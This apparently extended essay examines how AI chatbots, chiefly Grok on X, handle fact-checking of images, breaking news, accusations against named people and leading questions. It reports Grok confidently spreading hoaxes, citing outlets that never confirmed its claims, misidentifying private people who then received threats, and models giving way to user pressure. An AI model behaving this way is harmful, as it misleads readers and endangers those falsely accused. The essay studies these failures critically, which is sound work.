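NewsGuard counted declining to answer as a failure because it did not tell users that the video was fake. That makes sense as a measure of how well chatbots protect people from fakes, but it gives an honest "I can't tell" the same score as a false assurance. The test also used only fake videos, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have had a perfect score, and the results cannot show how often chatbots dismiss genuine footage.

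*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested four models on 200 real photos of the sort people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, along with 1,200 AI-generated imitations. The models never called a real photo fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from the generator that was hardest to detect. The 136 people who took the same test were right 64.8% of the time, and did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators.

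A warning from a detector like this deserves attention, but a clean result is almost no evidence that a picture is real. If the picture is equally likely to be real or fake, a clean result from a detector that misses 94.1% of fakes raises the chance that it is real from 50% to only 1 / (1 + 0.941), or about 52%. Yet Grok gave this sort of assurance in public when users asked about a deepfake of a Pakistani military spokesman. It replied, "There is no evidence suggesting it is AI-generated."

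Video is no easier. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other events and 16,056 generated ones. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on real and on fake clips, so guessing would score 50%. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 63%. Specialised detectors caught 46.0% of the fakes, but only 1.4% after the team simulated the effects of sharing videos on social media. An assistant on X usually has only a shared copy to work with.

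These tests check whether AI made a file, but in the Minab replies Grok was wrong about the place and date. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports a 2025 test of seven models on news photos, in which only 14 of 280 answers gave the correct location, date and photographer.

Newer systems that search the web do better, at least when there is an original to find. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 222 manipulated videos that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had failed to identify as manipulated just by viewing them. The models had to search for related footage and explain what was false. GPT-5.5 did best, finding 88% of the false points where editors had put real footage into a false context, but only 11 to 17% where AI had altered the video. Every video was manipulated, so the test did not include a case like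 Minab, a new and genuine clip for which a search should find no older original.

Wang and colleagues tested models on 1,527 images, including factually correct ones, and asked whether the situation in each was factual, regardless of whether AI had made the image. Without tools, GPT-5.5 had a balanced accuracy of 76% but gave sufficient evidence for its verdict on only 4% of the images. With search and image tools, its accuracy rose to just 78%, but it gave sufficient evidence half the time. The gain in evidence matters more for a public referee because it lets readers check the verdict. Even with the same tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 70% of the factually correct images. The models had to choose between "supported" and "refuted", with no option to express uncertainty.

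### How to decline usefully

Tabrizy verified the Minab video, and other researchers were already sharing its location online. An assistant that had found one of their posts and checked it against the video could have answered "Minab" and linked to the evidence. An assistant that hadn't done so should have declined to answer and said that it hadn't verified the location itself, without implying that the video was unverifiable.

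An assistant that declined to judge any video would never be wrong, but it would be no use when a watermark or an old copy settles the matter. So it should do the checks it can, then tell people what it checked, what is missing and what would settle the question. If Grok had searched posts and news reports on 1 March without finding a published geolocation, it could have replied:

> As of 1 March, news agencies report that a school in Minab, Iran, was hit on 28 February. I can't confirm that this video shows it. I found no older copy, but I searched by text, not by image. I have no evidence that it is from Peshawar or Kabul. Matching the building to satellite images would settle where it was filmed.

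This reply fits easily within Grok's usual length. It answers the question about the event, leaves the question about the video open, and gives people in the thread something to look for. But it would be dishonest if Grok had not run the search.

An assistant that refuses can also describe what is in the picture. Mahadevan told ASL19 that people should ask chatbots narrow questions, such as what text is visible, which details are too blurred to identify and what they would need to confirm elsewhere. An assistant can answer these even if the user only typed "is this real?", but it has to be careful. When users asked Grok to read the writing on a missile in an AI-generated image, it said "Death to Israel", but the words were "In memory of Epstein Island victims".

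Operators could make honest refusals more common without improving detection. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated", but ChatGPT itself seldom disclosed this. OpenAI could put that statement in ChatGPT's standing instructions.

### When doubt helps deniers

The main objection to declining is that it can help people who want to dismiss real evidence. In 2018, legal scholars coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that convincing fakes give these people. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation only has to "create an interval of doubt", even if it doesn't survive verification. After Iran's foreign minister posted an authentic photo of freshly dug graves for the Minab victims, some opposition accounts called it AI-generated. If Grok had replied that it couldn't verify the photo, those accounts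 could have posted a screenshot of the reply as support.

Grok told users that the graves were in Jakarta, which was worse than an honest refusal because a false location gives deniers a specific story to repeat. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Gemini also misidentified the photo, and that between them the two assistants placed it in Turkey or Indonesia. But the objection still has force, because many people will read "I can't verify this" as a polite way of saying "this is fake".

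Wording can reduce that risk. The assistant should report what is known about the event before it mentions doubts about the footage, and say that it has no evidence of fakery if that is true. It should require as much proof for "this is old" or "this is AI" as for "this is genuine". It should call a video recycled only if it can link to the earlier copy. Anyone who opened Grok's NBC link would have seen that it didn't lead to one.

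The assistant must not treat gaps in the evidence as signs of fakery either. During Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, people sent out photos that showed only blood on the pavement, because it was too dangerous to raise the phone any higher. Guards at checkpoints searched phones for protest footage. Alimardani and Rigot recommend recording apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses control the identifying data attached to their evidence. An assistant that trusted only footage with a full record of its origin would disadvantage the witnesses in the most danger.

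Even a carefully worded refusal leaves some doubt until someone verifies the footage. The assistant can shorten that period by posting a reliable geolocation under its earlier reply once one appears.

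## Bondi Beach and Alex Pretti: stating uncertainty while news is breaking

When news is breaking, people ask an AI to settle disputed claims before reporters or police have established many of the facts. On the evening of 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them, and a video of the struggle spread widely. For part of that night, Grok told X users that the bystander in the video was somebody else.

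Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) gives the timeline. Less than three hours after the attack began, an article crediting a 43-year-old IT professional called Edward Crabtree with disarming a gunman appeared on X. It came from a website imitating a real Australian news outlet, and someone had registered the domain that day. Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, exposed the story on X at 12.20 a.m. Five minutes later Grok told a user that Crabtree had "heroically disarmed a gunman", and it said much the same to others for about an hour. It then began offering both names and later called the Crabtree story "AI-generated fake news", but at 4 a.m. it was still telling some users that Crabtree was the hero. Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* found no credible media report that a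 man of that name was involved.

*Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*, an AFP report in The Standard, lists other mistakes Grok made about the attack. Grok described the video of al Ahmed as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, and said a picture of him showed an Israeli hostage held by Hamas. It said another scene from the attack showed a tropical cyclone, and withdrew that only when a user pressed it to look again. It also called a genuine photo of a bloodied survivor "staged" or "fake", and people shared that answer to support the claim that he was an actor. xAI responded to AFP's request for comment with an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies."

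Startup Daily's writer doubted that Grok's version spread very far, since most people seemed to be asking it to back up what they already believed. That is probably true of Crabtree, but it is not much comfort to the survivor.

### Alex Pretti and the official account

Border Patrol officers shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse, in Minneapolis on 24 January 2026. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) says Grok "confidently spread misinformation" about the killing, among other events. He mentions it in passing and quotes no reply from Grok, so the case is more useful as an example of how hard the question was than as evidence of what Grok said or whether it corrected itself.

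The official account was itself in dispute. The Department of Homeland Security said that Pretti had approached officers with a handgun and that they fired in self-defence. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) reported that video showed him holding a phone before officers shot him. The manipulated image, made with Google's Gemini, appeared to support the department's account, although one officer in it had no head. *Trump officials' statements about Alex Pretti's fatal shooting by Border Patrol agents* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026) reported that two days after the shooting, the government had still offered no evidence for its early statements that Pretti attacked officers.

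An assistant that counts a government statement as confirmation would have got this wrong. The police are usually the best early source on a shooting, but here the officers' own department was a party to the dispute. The assistant should have attributed the claim to the department and said that video contradicted it.

### A rumour Grok handled well

On 13 June 2025, as Israel and Iran went to war, an X user accused Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, of secretly working for Israel and wrote that he was safe there. X counted more than four million views of the post, and many users asked Grok about it. DFRLab checked over 170 of the answers, and in all of them Grok said it could not verify the claim.

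That was the right verdict, and giving it 170 times is impressive because Grok has also contradicted itself about an airport within a minute. Grok could have added that the same user had posted the claim earlier as an April Fool's joke, which readers would surely have wanted to know.

The most likely reason Grok abstained about Qaani and not about Crabtree is what its searches returned. No public document could show that a general was secretly working for Israel, so Grok had little to repeat. For Crabtree, there was a page that looked like a news article, with quotes and a biography. If this explanation is right, Grok abstained because it found nothing, and it would have failed on Qaani too if someone had built a website about him. An assistant also needs to abstain when the evidence it finds is too weak.

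### When to rule and when to abstain

How sure should an assistant be before it rules? Suppose a right verdict scores 1, a wrong one scores −*c*, and abstaining scores 0. If the assistant has probability *p* of being right, ruling scores on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), so the assistant should rule on the claim when *p* is above that threshold and abstain when it is below.

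| Cost of a wrong verdict (*c*) | Rule only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

With *c* = 3, one wrong verdict cancels out three right ones. An assistant that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by giving a verdict. With *c* = 19, the same verdict loses 3 points on average.

Before the Community Note appeared on the June 2025 airport video, 34% of Grok's replies called the damage real, so at most 66% were right. At *c* = 3, the replies averaged at most −0.36, so Grok would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

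The rule works only if the assistant's confidence is accurate. An assistant that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time will clear the 75% threshold and lose an average of 0.6 points per verdict. Training can reward a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy. Without that training, the threshold does little good, because the model's confidence will exceed it on almost any claim.

Breaking news is also a special case because better evidence is coming. If the assistant abstains now, it can give a sound answer later. If that later answer is worth *v* points, the confidence threshold for answering now rises to (*c* + *v*)/(1 + *c*). For *c* = 3 and *v* = 0.5, it rises from 75% to 87.5%. At Bondi, waiting a few hours would have been enough. But the later answer is useful only if people see it, and about three quarters of the users in Bobek and colleagues' sample called on Grok only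 once. The assistant would therefore have to post the later answer in the thread without being asked again.

### Accusing a named person

Nobody can measure *c* exactly, but it varies between claims. If Grok wrongly says that a footballer is about to change clubs, some fans are disappointed and the club soon settles the matter, so a *c* of 1 or 3 seems about right for that claim.

Grok wrongly named Christi Hill as one of two officers in body-camera footage from December 2025, which showed police handcuffing Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student who had just been stabbed and later died. Hill had left the police in Hampshire, England, in April 2024. Q Radio's *Ex-police officer falsely identified by Grok in Henry Nowak arrest* reports that she received online abuse and that the force moved her to a safe location. Full Fact's *Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest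 circulate online* reports that, according to the police, people also sent death threats to an officer with no connection to the case. Grok was not the only source of the false names, but an apparently neutral answer from an AI gives a rumour more weight than another anonymous post would.

These accusations often start from a coincidence. In June 2025 Grok linked a Minnesota doctor to the man accused of murdering the state legislator Melissa Hortman, though the two men shared only a surname. The doctor's employer traced the error to an inaccurate social media post, according to KNSI's *Grok falsely links CentraCare physician to Minnesota lawmaker shooting suspect* (2025).

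An AI can accuse someone with a picture as well as a name. Earlier in January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok to "unmask" him and circulated the face it appeared to have generated. Experts told NPR (2026) that AI cannot reveal a masked person's face. It invents one, which may endanger anyone who resembles it.

In all these cases a mistake harms the person accused, while a correct answer does little good, because the police or a court will usually name the right person before long. A *c* of 99 doesn't seem excessive. It means the assistant should confirm an accusation only when it is more than 99% sure, which in practice would rule out nearly every identification based on posts and pictures.

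The two mistakes also need separate values of *c*. Wrongly confirming that Hill was at the arrest put her in danger, while wrongly denying it would have done much less harm. With *c* = 99 for a false confirmation and *c* = 3 for a false denial, the assistant would confirm an accusation it considered more than 99% likely to be true, deny one it considered less than 25% likely, and abstain in between. The values would change if, for example, the police were looking for an armed suspect, since telling people that a dangerous man is harmless could get someone killed.

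### What constant abstention costs

An assistant that never rules on disputed claims won't defame anybody, but it scores zero. Suppose people ask it 100 questions and it could answer 60 of them with 95% accuracy. At *c* = 3, each of those answers is worth 0.8 points, so refusing them all gives up 48 points and leaves people who asked reasonable questions without the good answers they could have had.

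Some questions need a direct answer. According to rdnewsNOW's *X’s AI chatbot claims Carney isn’t PM, Russian video set in Toronto* (2025), Grok told users several times in late 2025 that Mark Carney, then prime minister of Canada, "has never been Prime Minister." Replying "I can't verify that" would have been less wrong, but still a ridiculous answer to such a basic question.

Abstaining can also help a hoax. Once there were solid reports about al Ahmed, an assistant that refused to choose between him and Crabtree would have treated an invented man as a serious candidate. If an assistant gives the same refusal to every question, people learn nothing from it. Grok's answer about Qaani was informative partly because Grok usually gives a verdict. It declined to do so on only about 2% of the posts in Wack and Warren's data.

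### How to state uncertainty

When an AI states uncertainty about breaking news, it should give the time, since a reasonable reply may look absurd a few hours later. It should then separate confirmed claims from unconfirmed ones and say what evidence would change its answer.

It must also say who confirmed the claim. Naming a respected outlet isn't enough, because Grok has repeatedly named outlets that had not confirmed what it said. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* reports that when Grok mistook al Ahmed for a hostage, it said that the man's family, the Times of Israel and CNN had confirmed his identity. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Grok named an innocent man as the alleged suspect, "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News", according to NewsGuard's account in the AI Incident Database. A link is better because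 it lets readers catch false attributions, as a user did with Grok's NBC link in the Minab case.

One X user who believed the Bondi hoax asked Grok, "who's edward crabtree?" Here is a weak answer, similar to what Grok was saying when it began to waver:

> Some reports identify the bystander who disarmed a gunman at Bondi Beach as Edward Crabtree, while others name Ahmed al Ahmed. The situation is still developing, so early details may be wrong.

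Although this sounds careful and each sentence is defensible, it gives a day-old website the same standing as real journalism, and a reader can't tell which "sources" are which. The warning at the end could apply to any story.

If Grok had looked into the website and found news reports naming al Ahmed, it could have written:

> This person probably doesn't exist. As of 12.30 a.m. in Sydney, the name traces back to one website, registered on Sunday, whose article misidentifies the police commissioner. News outlets name the man who disarmed the gunman as Ahmed al Ahmed (link). A police statement naming him would settle it, but I haven't found one.

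The second reply is more decisive than the first. The assistant rejects the Crabtree claim because it has good reason to, and expresses uncertainty only about the point police had not yet confirmed. The article named a former police commissioner as the current one, which an assistant can check in seconds.

### Withdrawing a wrong reply

Grok corrected some of its Bondi errors, but mostly by giving different answers to people who asked later, without telling those who had read the earlier answers.

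By then a wrong answer may already have spread. After a shooting in Idaho killed two firefighters in June 2025, Grok wrote that the suspect, Wess Roley, had a "prior arrest for assault in 2024". Authorities found no adult criminal record in a national check. But an X user had posted screenshots of Grok's answer the day after the shooting, and PolitiFact's *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley* reports that the claims went viral. A month later Grok said that a new photo of a hungry girl in Gaza showed a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. Users repeated this and demanded that X flag the genuine photo as misinformation, according to RTÉ.

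xAI could do far more than it does to correct Grok's false replies, though no correction will reach everyone who saw a screenshot. xAI has a copy of every reply Grok has posted, so once it knows that Crabtree is a hoax, it can find every reply that names him and post a correction under it. The correction should quote the false claim so that people who search for those words find the correction too. X could also search the images on its platform for the text of a withdrawn reply and attach the correction to any screenshots. It can't do this for screenshots on other platforms, which is a good reason to include the time and a link in the original reply.

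The best compromise between deleting a wrong reply and leaving it up is for the operator to replace the text with a notice at the same address, saying that Grok made a false claim there and has withdrawn it. Leaving the reply up keeps an accusation in public view. Deleting it leaves screenshots as the only record, and anyone who looks for the original finds nothing to contradict the screenshots. If the claim accused a private person, the notice should leave out the name unless that person wants it included, since even "X is not a murderer" puts the name next to "murderer" in search results.

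People will also show the assistant a screenshot of a reply and ask whether it wrote it. The assistant should be able to look up the reply and say "yes, and it was wrong". If it cannot see its earlier replies, it may wrongly deny having written one, which would add a second false statement to the first.

### Who is legally responsible

On 6 August 2025 Grok answered a German user with a list of organisations it described as relying heavily on state funding. The list included the campaigning association Campact, which according to Grok got a high share of its money from the federal government. Grok cited the news programme Tagesschau and parliamentary reports. Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and went to court.

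The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for Campact on 23 September. Its order, LG Hamburg (2025), forbids xAI to repeat the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post, because xAI runs the @grok account and had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it there. They also held that users take Grok's posts as factual claims and will give them particular weight because Grok describes its answers as based on facts.

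The court did not investigate Campact's finances. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to show that the claim was credible, but it submitted nothing. This gives operators a strong reason to have the assistant keep its evidence. The judges acted without a hearing partly because the post was still online seven weeks after Grok wrote it.

The order is only interim. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, xAI could challenge it, and the main proceedings were still pending. When heise tested Grok afterwards, Grok correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact, but it mentioned its own part in spreading the claim only when asked about the order.

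A second German court has since taken a similar view of Google. Two publishers complained that the AI summary above Google's search results connected them with fraud. One version began with "Yes" and said there were signs of fraudulent schemes. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich Regional Court treated the summary as Google's own statement, partly because the summary linked the publishers to other companies though none of the web pages it cited did. Google therefore could not use the legal protections that cover search engines and hosts of other people's content. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court replied that users' ability to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. The court did not decide whether Google must check a summary only after someone complains, because the publishers had complained.

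This was also an interim ruling, and it concerned search rather than replies on social media. But its reasoning fits a tagged reply at least as well, because Grok posts under its own handle and often gives no links at all. The Munich judges also noted that the summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable. Leaving out a clear statement of doubt evidently doesn't help an operator, though it doesn't follow that including one would protect it.

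American law has so far been more favorable to AI companies. In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters lost a defamation case against OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that the only person who received the statement had seen several warnings about errors and concluded that it was false. An operator could hardly say the same about a public reply, because strangers read it in the thread, without the warning on X's help page, and some of them believe it.

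Another American case may test this further. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google, saying its Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit, according to Claims Journal (2026). She relied on ordinary defamation law at this stage and has not decided whether Google is liable.

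## Users who want an ally: leading questions put to Grok

Many people who tag Grok in an argument already know which answer they want. Mei and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, have done the fullest study of what these users ask. They collected 41,735 English exchanges between 15 August and 17 November 2025, sampling up to 500 a day in proportion to Grok's hourly traffic. They kept each of Grok's replies along with the post that tagged Grok and, where they existed, the post that user was replying to and the first post in the thread.

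Four authors read 200 conversations a week for three weeks and defined ten kinds of request, plus "other". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorted the whole collection, giving an exchange more than one category when several fitted. It put 51% of exchanges under general information, 21.7% under fact-checking, 18.9% under supporting the user's argument and 13.5% under debating with Grok.

These shares are approximate. Two of the authors also sorted 100 of the exchanges, and Gemini's labels agreed with theirs at 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The authors had refined their instructions to Gemini on the same exchanges, so the score is probably too high. Gemini also sometimes labeled an argument with Grok as a request for facts, which would make the 13.5% too low. Bobek and colleagues, who gave each prompt a single label, counted 17.8% as verification and 12.5% as debate in the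 spring of 2025.

### The ten roles

Someone who asks for a fact may want to use it against somebody, so the team also looked at what role Grok played. Two authors identified ten roles by reading 1,002 exchanges in their full threads. A newer Gemini model then assigned one role to every exchange, and its agreement with people on 99 new exchanges was 0.76.

| Role | How users treat Grok | Share |
|---|---|---|
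| Oracle | As able to answer almost anything | 34.6% |
| Advocate | As support for their own side | 19.4% |
| Adversary | As an opponent to argue with | 12.2% |
| Truth Arbiter | As the judge of a disputed claim | 11.2% |
| Creative Partner | As a collaborator on jokes, stories and games | 7.4% |
| Platform Guardian | As a defender of accuracy and civility on X | 5.3% |
| Stooge | As a tool of Musk, the left or the mainstream media | 5.0% |
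| Platform Insider | As a source on X and its users | 3.0% |
| Research Subject | As a curiosity to question about itself | 1.4% |
| Advisor | As someone to ask for advice or an opinion | 0.6% |

In the Truth Arbiter role, which is closest to a public referee, Grok is asked whether a disputed claim is true, such as a rumour that Donald Trump had died in office. As an Advocate, it is asked to back up what the user has already said. As an Adversary, it disagrees with a user, who then argues with it, sometimes at length. These three roles made up 42.8% of the exchanges. The Advocate role was most common among users whose profiles were about political identity, at 31.4%.

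The people coding the posts often disagreed about whether a user wanted information or support in an argument, even though they could read the whole thread at leisure. An assistant is unlikely to do better in a few seconds, but it doesn't need to, because the user's motive doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

People have a good reason to recruit Grok, since it may protect them from personal attacks. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 corrections, some that people wrote themselves and some that called on Grok. Within a day, 72% of the corrections people wrote themselves had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of those that called on Grok had. People who tag Grok may also be politer or choose calmer threads, so Grok may not account for the whole difference.

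Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy, which is an AI's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Grok often defended its answers with phrases like "I stand by the facts", though it apologised and changed its view when it decided that it had relied on a biased source. This was the researchers' impression from reading posts, and they did not measure a rate. They were also describing the Adversary role, in which Grok had already disagreed with somebody. Exchanges in which Grok wrongly agreed with a user would more likely count under Advocate, and the study did not check how many Advocate answers were true.

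### How a question can lead

The simplest leading questions invite a yes, and Mei and colleagues found many that began "isn't it the case that" or "am I not right that". Such questions don't necessarily make a model agree. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of questions that end in "right?", cites an earlier experiment in which asking models to agree with a statement biased them towards "no".

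A false premise is harder to spot because the question is about something else. In April 2026 NewsGuard asked Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, which Iranian force had struck an Israeli military satellite centre on 9 March. Le Chat said it was either the Revolutionary Guard or Hezbollah. Blachez (2026) explains in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* that Hezbollah had hit a satellite centre that day, but it was a civilian one belonging to the Luxembourg-based company SES. Le Chat was unsure who had struck the site but accepted that it was military.

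Users can also demand a one-word answer, as in "Yes or no, did Iran hit it?", which leaves Grok no room to say that somebody else did. *Don't Change My View* reprints the prompt for the Grok 4 chat assistant, which lets the model ignore a format that a user forces on a "subjective political question". Grok should have the same freedom with factual claims, where one word can mislead just as badly.

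Sometimes a user asks a reasonable question and gets a true answer, but wants the answer for what it seems to prove. One user in Mei and colleagues' data kept asking Grok for names, ten at a time, of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19. Even if every name was correct, the list couldn't show how much more likely unvaccinated people were to die.

A user who dislikes Grok's answer can keep objecting until Grok concedes. Other users quote one of Grok's earlier replies as proof, which is easier than asking again because they can choose the reply that suits them.

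### When only the wording changes

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, put about 13,000 claims to several models in five wordings. One of the false claims was that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile. The table paraphrases the five wordings and gives the share of all false claims that two of the models rejected with reasoning switched on.

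| Wording | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Sphinx east of the Nile? | 84.0% | 79.2% |
| I've heard it is. Can you tell me more? | 79.2% | 71.1% |
| Everyone accepts that it is. Can you give more evidence? | 76.4% | 66.7% |
| I have good sources for this. Help me write an article confirming it. | 70.3% | 61.4% |
| Write a report confirming it. | 58.8% | 63.3% |

People in a thread rarely ask for a report, so the first three rows are the most relevant to Grok. When the question treated the claim as accepted instead of asking neutrally, Gemini's score fell by 7.6 points and GPT-5 Mini's by 12.5. But both models got better at confirming true claims, with Gemini's score on those rising from 80.3% to 86.1%. The wording made both models more likely to agree with a claim, whether or not it was true.

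That experiment did not involve web search, but search doesn't always prevent a chatbot from giving in to leading questions. Blachez reports that the free version of Le Chat, which can search the web, repeated one of ten false claims about the Iran war when asked neutrally, six when the question assumed the claim was true, and eight when asked to turn the claim into something like a news story or social media post. In French the figures were one, seven and nine. Ten claims is a small sample, but a rise from one to six is unlikely to be due to chance. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends such prompts, which some critics say are designed to provoke falsehoods, on the sensible grounds that some users do come to chatbots to validate what they believe.

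In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions, stating the user's opinion in 21 ways. Accuracy fell most with the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it fell by 29 percentage points, to 28%. But that wording asks what "we" think, so X is a reasonable answer and the drop is less alarming than it looks. No other wording lowered accuracy by more than 16 points, even one that began with "We think" but asked what the model thought. Users' claims to be experts made little difference.

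These figures set only a minimum for the flip rate, which is the share of claims on which the verdict changes when only the wording changes. The share of false claims that Gemini rejected fell by 7.6 percentage points, so its verdict must have changed on at least 7.6% of them. It may have changed on many more if some changes cancelled out.

A flip rate also needs a baseline, so *Framing Matters* (2026) includes neutral paraphrases. Any two of Grok's replies about the fake airport video had roughly a 43% chance of contradicting each other. A 43% flip rate between a neutral and a leading question about the video would therefore be no evidence that the wording mattered.

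Another good test is to put both sides of a dispute to the assistant and see whether it agrees with both. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found agreement rates of 100% and 0% for the two sides of a question about the Earth's shape, but 90% and 74% for the two sides of a less clear-cut claim about sugar.

### Pressure after an unwelcome answer

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations about 760,000 times, with and without a line of pushback, to subtract changes that would have happened anyway. In conversations about whether an action in a short story was wrong, GPT-5 Mini reversed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without pushback when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed its answer without offering another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were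 13 and 22 points. Claude Opus 5 did not give way to either. Across ten models, resistance to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to resistance to the other, so a single test can be quite misleading about how firm an assistant is.

The models also gave in to pushback more often, by nearly 40 points, on stories where their verdicts had been split before anyone objected. Moral judgements differ from news claims, but if the same is true of news, pushback will work best on breaking stories, when there is little evidence.

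Changing an answer under pressure isn't always bad, and a flip rate alone can't tell a correction from a surrender. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) counts them separately. When users pushed back, the two models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. Suppose the first model starts out right on 70% of questions and users challenge every answer. Afterwards it is right on about

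0.70 × (1 − 0.418) + 0.30 × 0.125 = 0.44,

or 44% of them.

Training may be part of the reason. *SPINE* (2026), which tests models under many rounds of pressure, points out that developers train models to refuse to endorse stereotypes but do not similarly train them to defend a correct fact against a persistent user.

Quoting an earlier reply can have the opposite effect and make a model keep an answer it should drop. Huang and Zhang also planted answers in the conversations as if the model had written them, and every model tended to stick to them. In the arithmetic part of the study, planted working could lead a model to keep a wrong answer as well as a right one. A quotation in a user's post differs somewhat from a planted answer, but the assistant should still check the claim again and not treat its earlier opinion as evidence.

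### Was Grok really less sycophantic?

None of the studies by Sathyanathan and colleagues, Seo and colleagues, or Huang and Zhang tested Grok, which may have been unusually resistant to leading questions in the autumn of 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 went along with the user 7% of the time. Its successor, Grok 4.1, did so 19% of the time with reasoning and 23% without, even though xAI had trained it to be less sycophantic. xAI gradually introduced early versions of Grok 4.1 on X between 1 and 14 November. Most of the exchanges that Mei and colleagues collected came before that, so their impression may be accurate for the model that xAI was replacing.

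Search may also have made Grok firmer. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that models were less sycophantic about medical questions when their answers were grounded in source material. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that the wording of a health question shifted the answers even when the model had documents to work from.

The subject probably matters at least as much. *Why LLMs Give In* found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. If many of the people arguing with Grok were defending well-known conspiracy theories, Grok would have looked independent without facing much of a test.

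So the experiments are better evidence about leading questions in general, though they don't prove Mei and colleagues wrong. They test how a model responds to the same claim in different words, whereas an exchange on X shows only what Grok told one user, not what it would have told that user's opponent.

### One claim, three wordings

Suppose that three people ask about the satellite centre:

| Wording | Question |
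|---|---|
| Neutral | Did Iran destroy an Israeli military satellite centre on 9 March? |
| Hopeful | Iran wiped out Israel's military satellite centre on 9 March, right? |
| Hostile | Tell this clown Iran never hit a satellite centre. Yes or no? |

The literal answer to the first two is "no". The literal answer to the third is "yes, that's correct", because Hezbollah carried out the strike, but the user could then use that answer to suggest that nobody had hit anything. All three people should get the same reply:

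> Iran did not destroy an Israeli military satellite centre on 9 March 2026. That day, Hezbollah hit a civilian satellite centre belonging to the company SES (link). This answer was checked on 28 April 2026.

The reply puts the claim and the verdict in one sentence, so it makes sense in a screenshot without the question. It doesn't open with "yes" or "no", which would mean different things under different questions. The second sentence corrects the false premise, and the hostile user learns from it that there was a strike. If someone crops the reply after the first sentence, the remaining text is still true.

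The reply also ignores the insult. According to *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of another collection of Grok's exchanges, Grok usually responds to provocation with a light remark and a change of subject. That works well when somebody is only trying to bait it, but Grok should still give a verdict when a rude question is about a checkable claim.

The operator can split the work into two steps so that differently worded questions about the same claim are more likely to get identical replies. The first step restates the claim as a neutral question, and the second investigates it without seeing the user's wording. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and even more so when users wrote in the first person. Rewriting the question removes both cues but can also remove a detail the user cared about, so the assistant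 should compare its reply with the original question before posting.

### When the literal answer is enough

Most narrow questions should get narrow answers, and people are irritated when an assistant corrects something they never said. Looking for hidden premises can also make a model worse at ordinary questions, as *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found for models that are poor at checking premises.

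Leading questions are difficult when a true answer supports a misleading argument. Suppose a city had 40 murders in the year its mayor took office, 20 the year before last and 22 last year. A critic asks Grok, "Murders went up last year, didn't they?" They did, by 10%. A supporter asks, "Murders have almost halved under this mayor, right?" They have, by 45%. If the thread is about whether the city has become more dangerous under the mayor, each literal answer supports the side of the user who asked. Grok should give both users all three figures.

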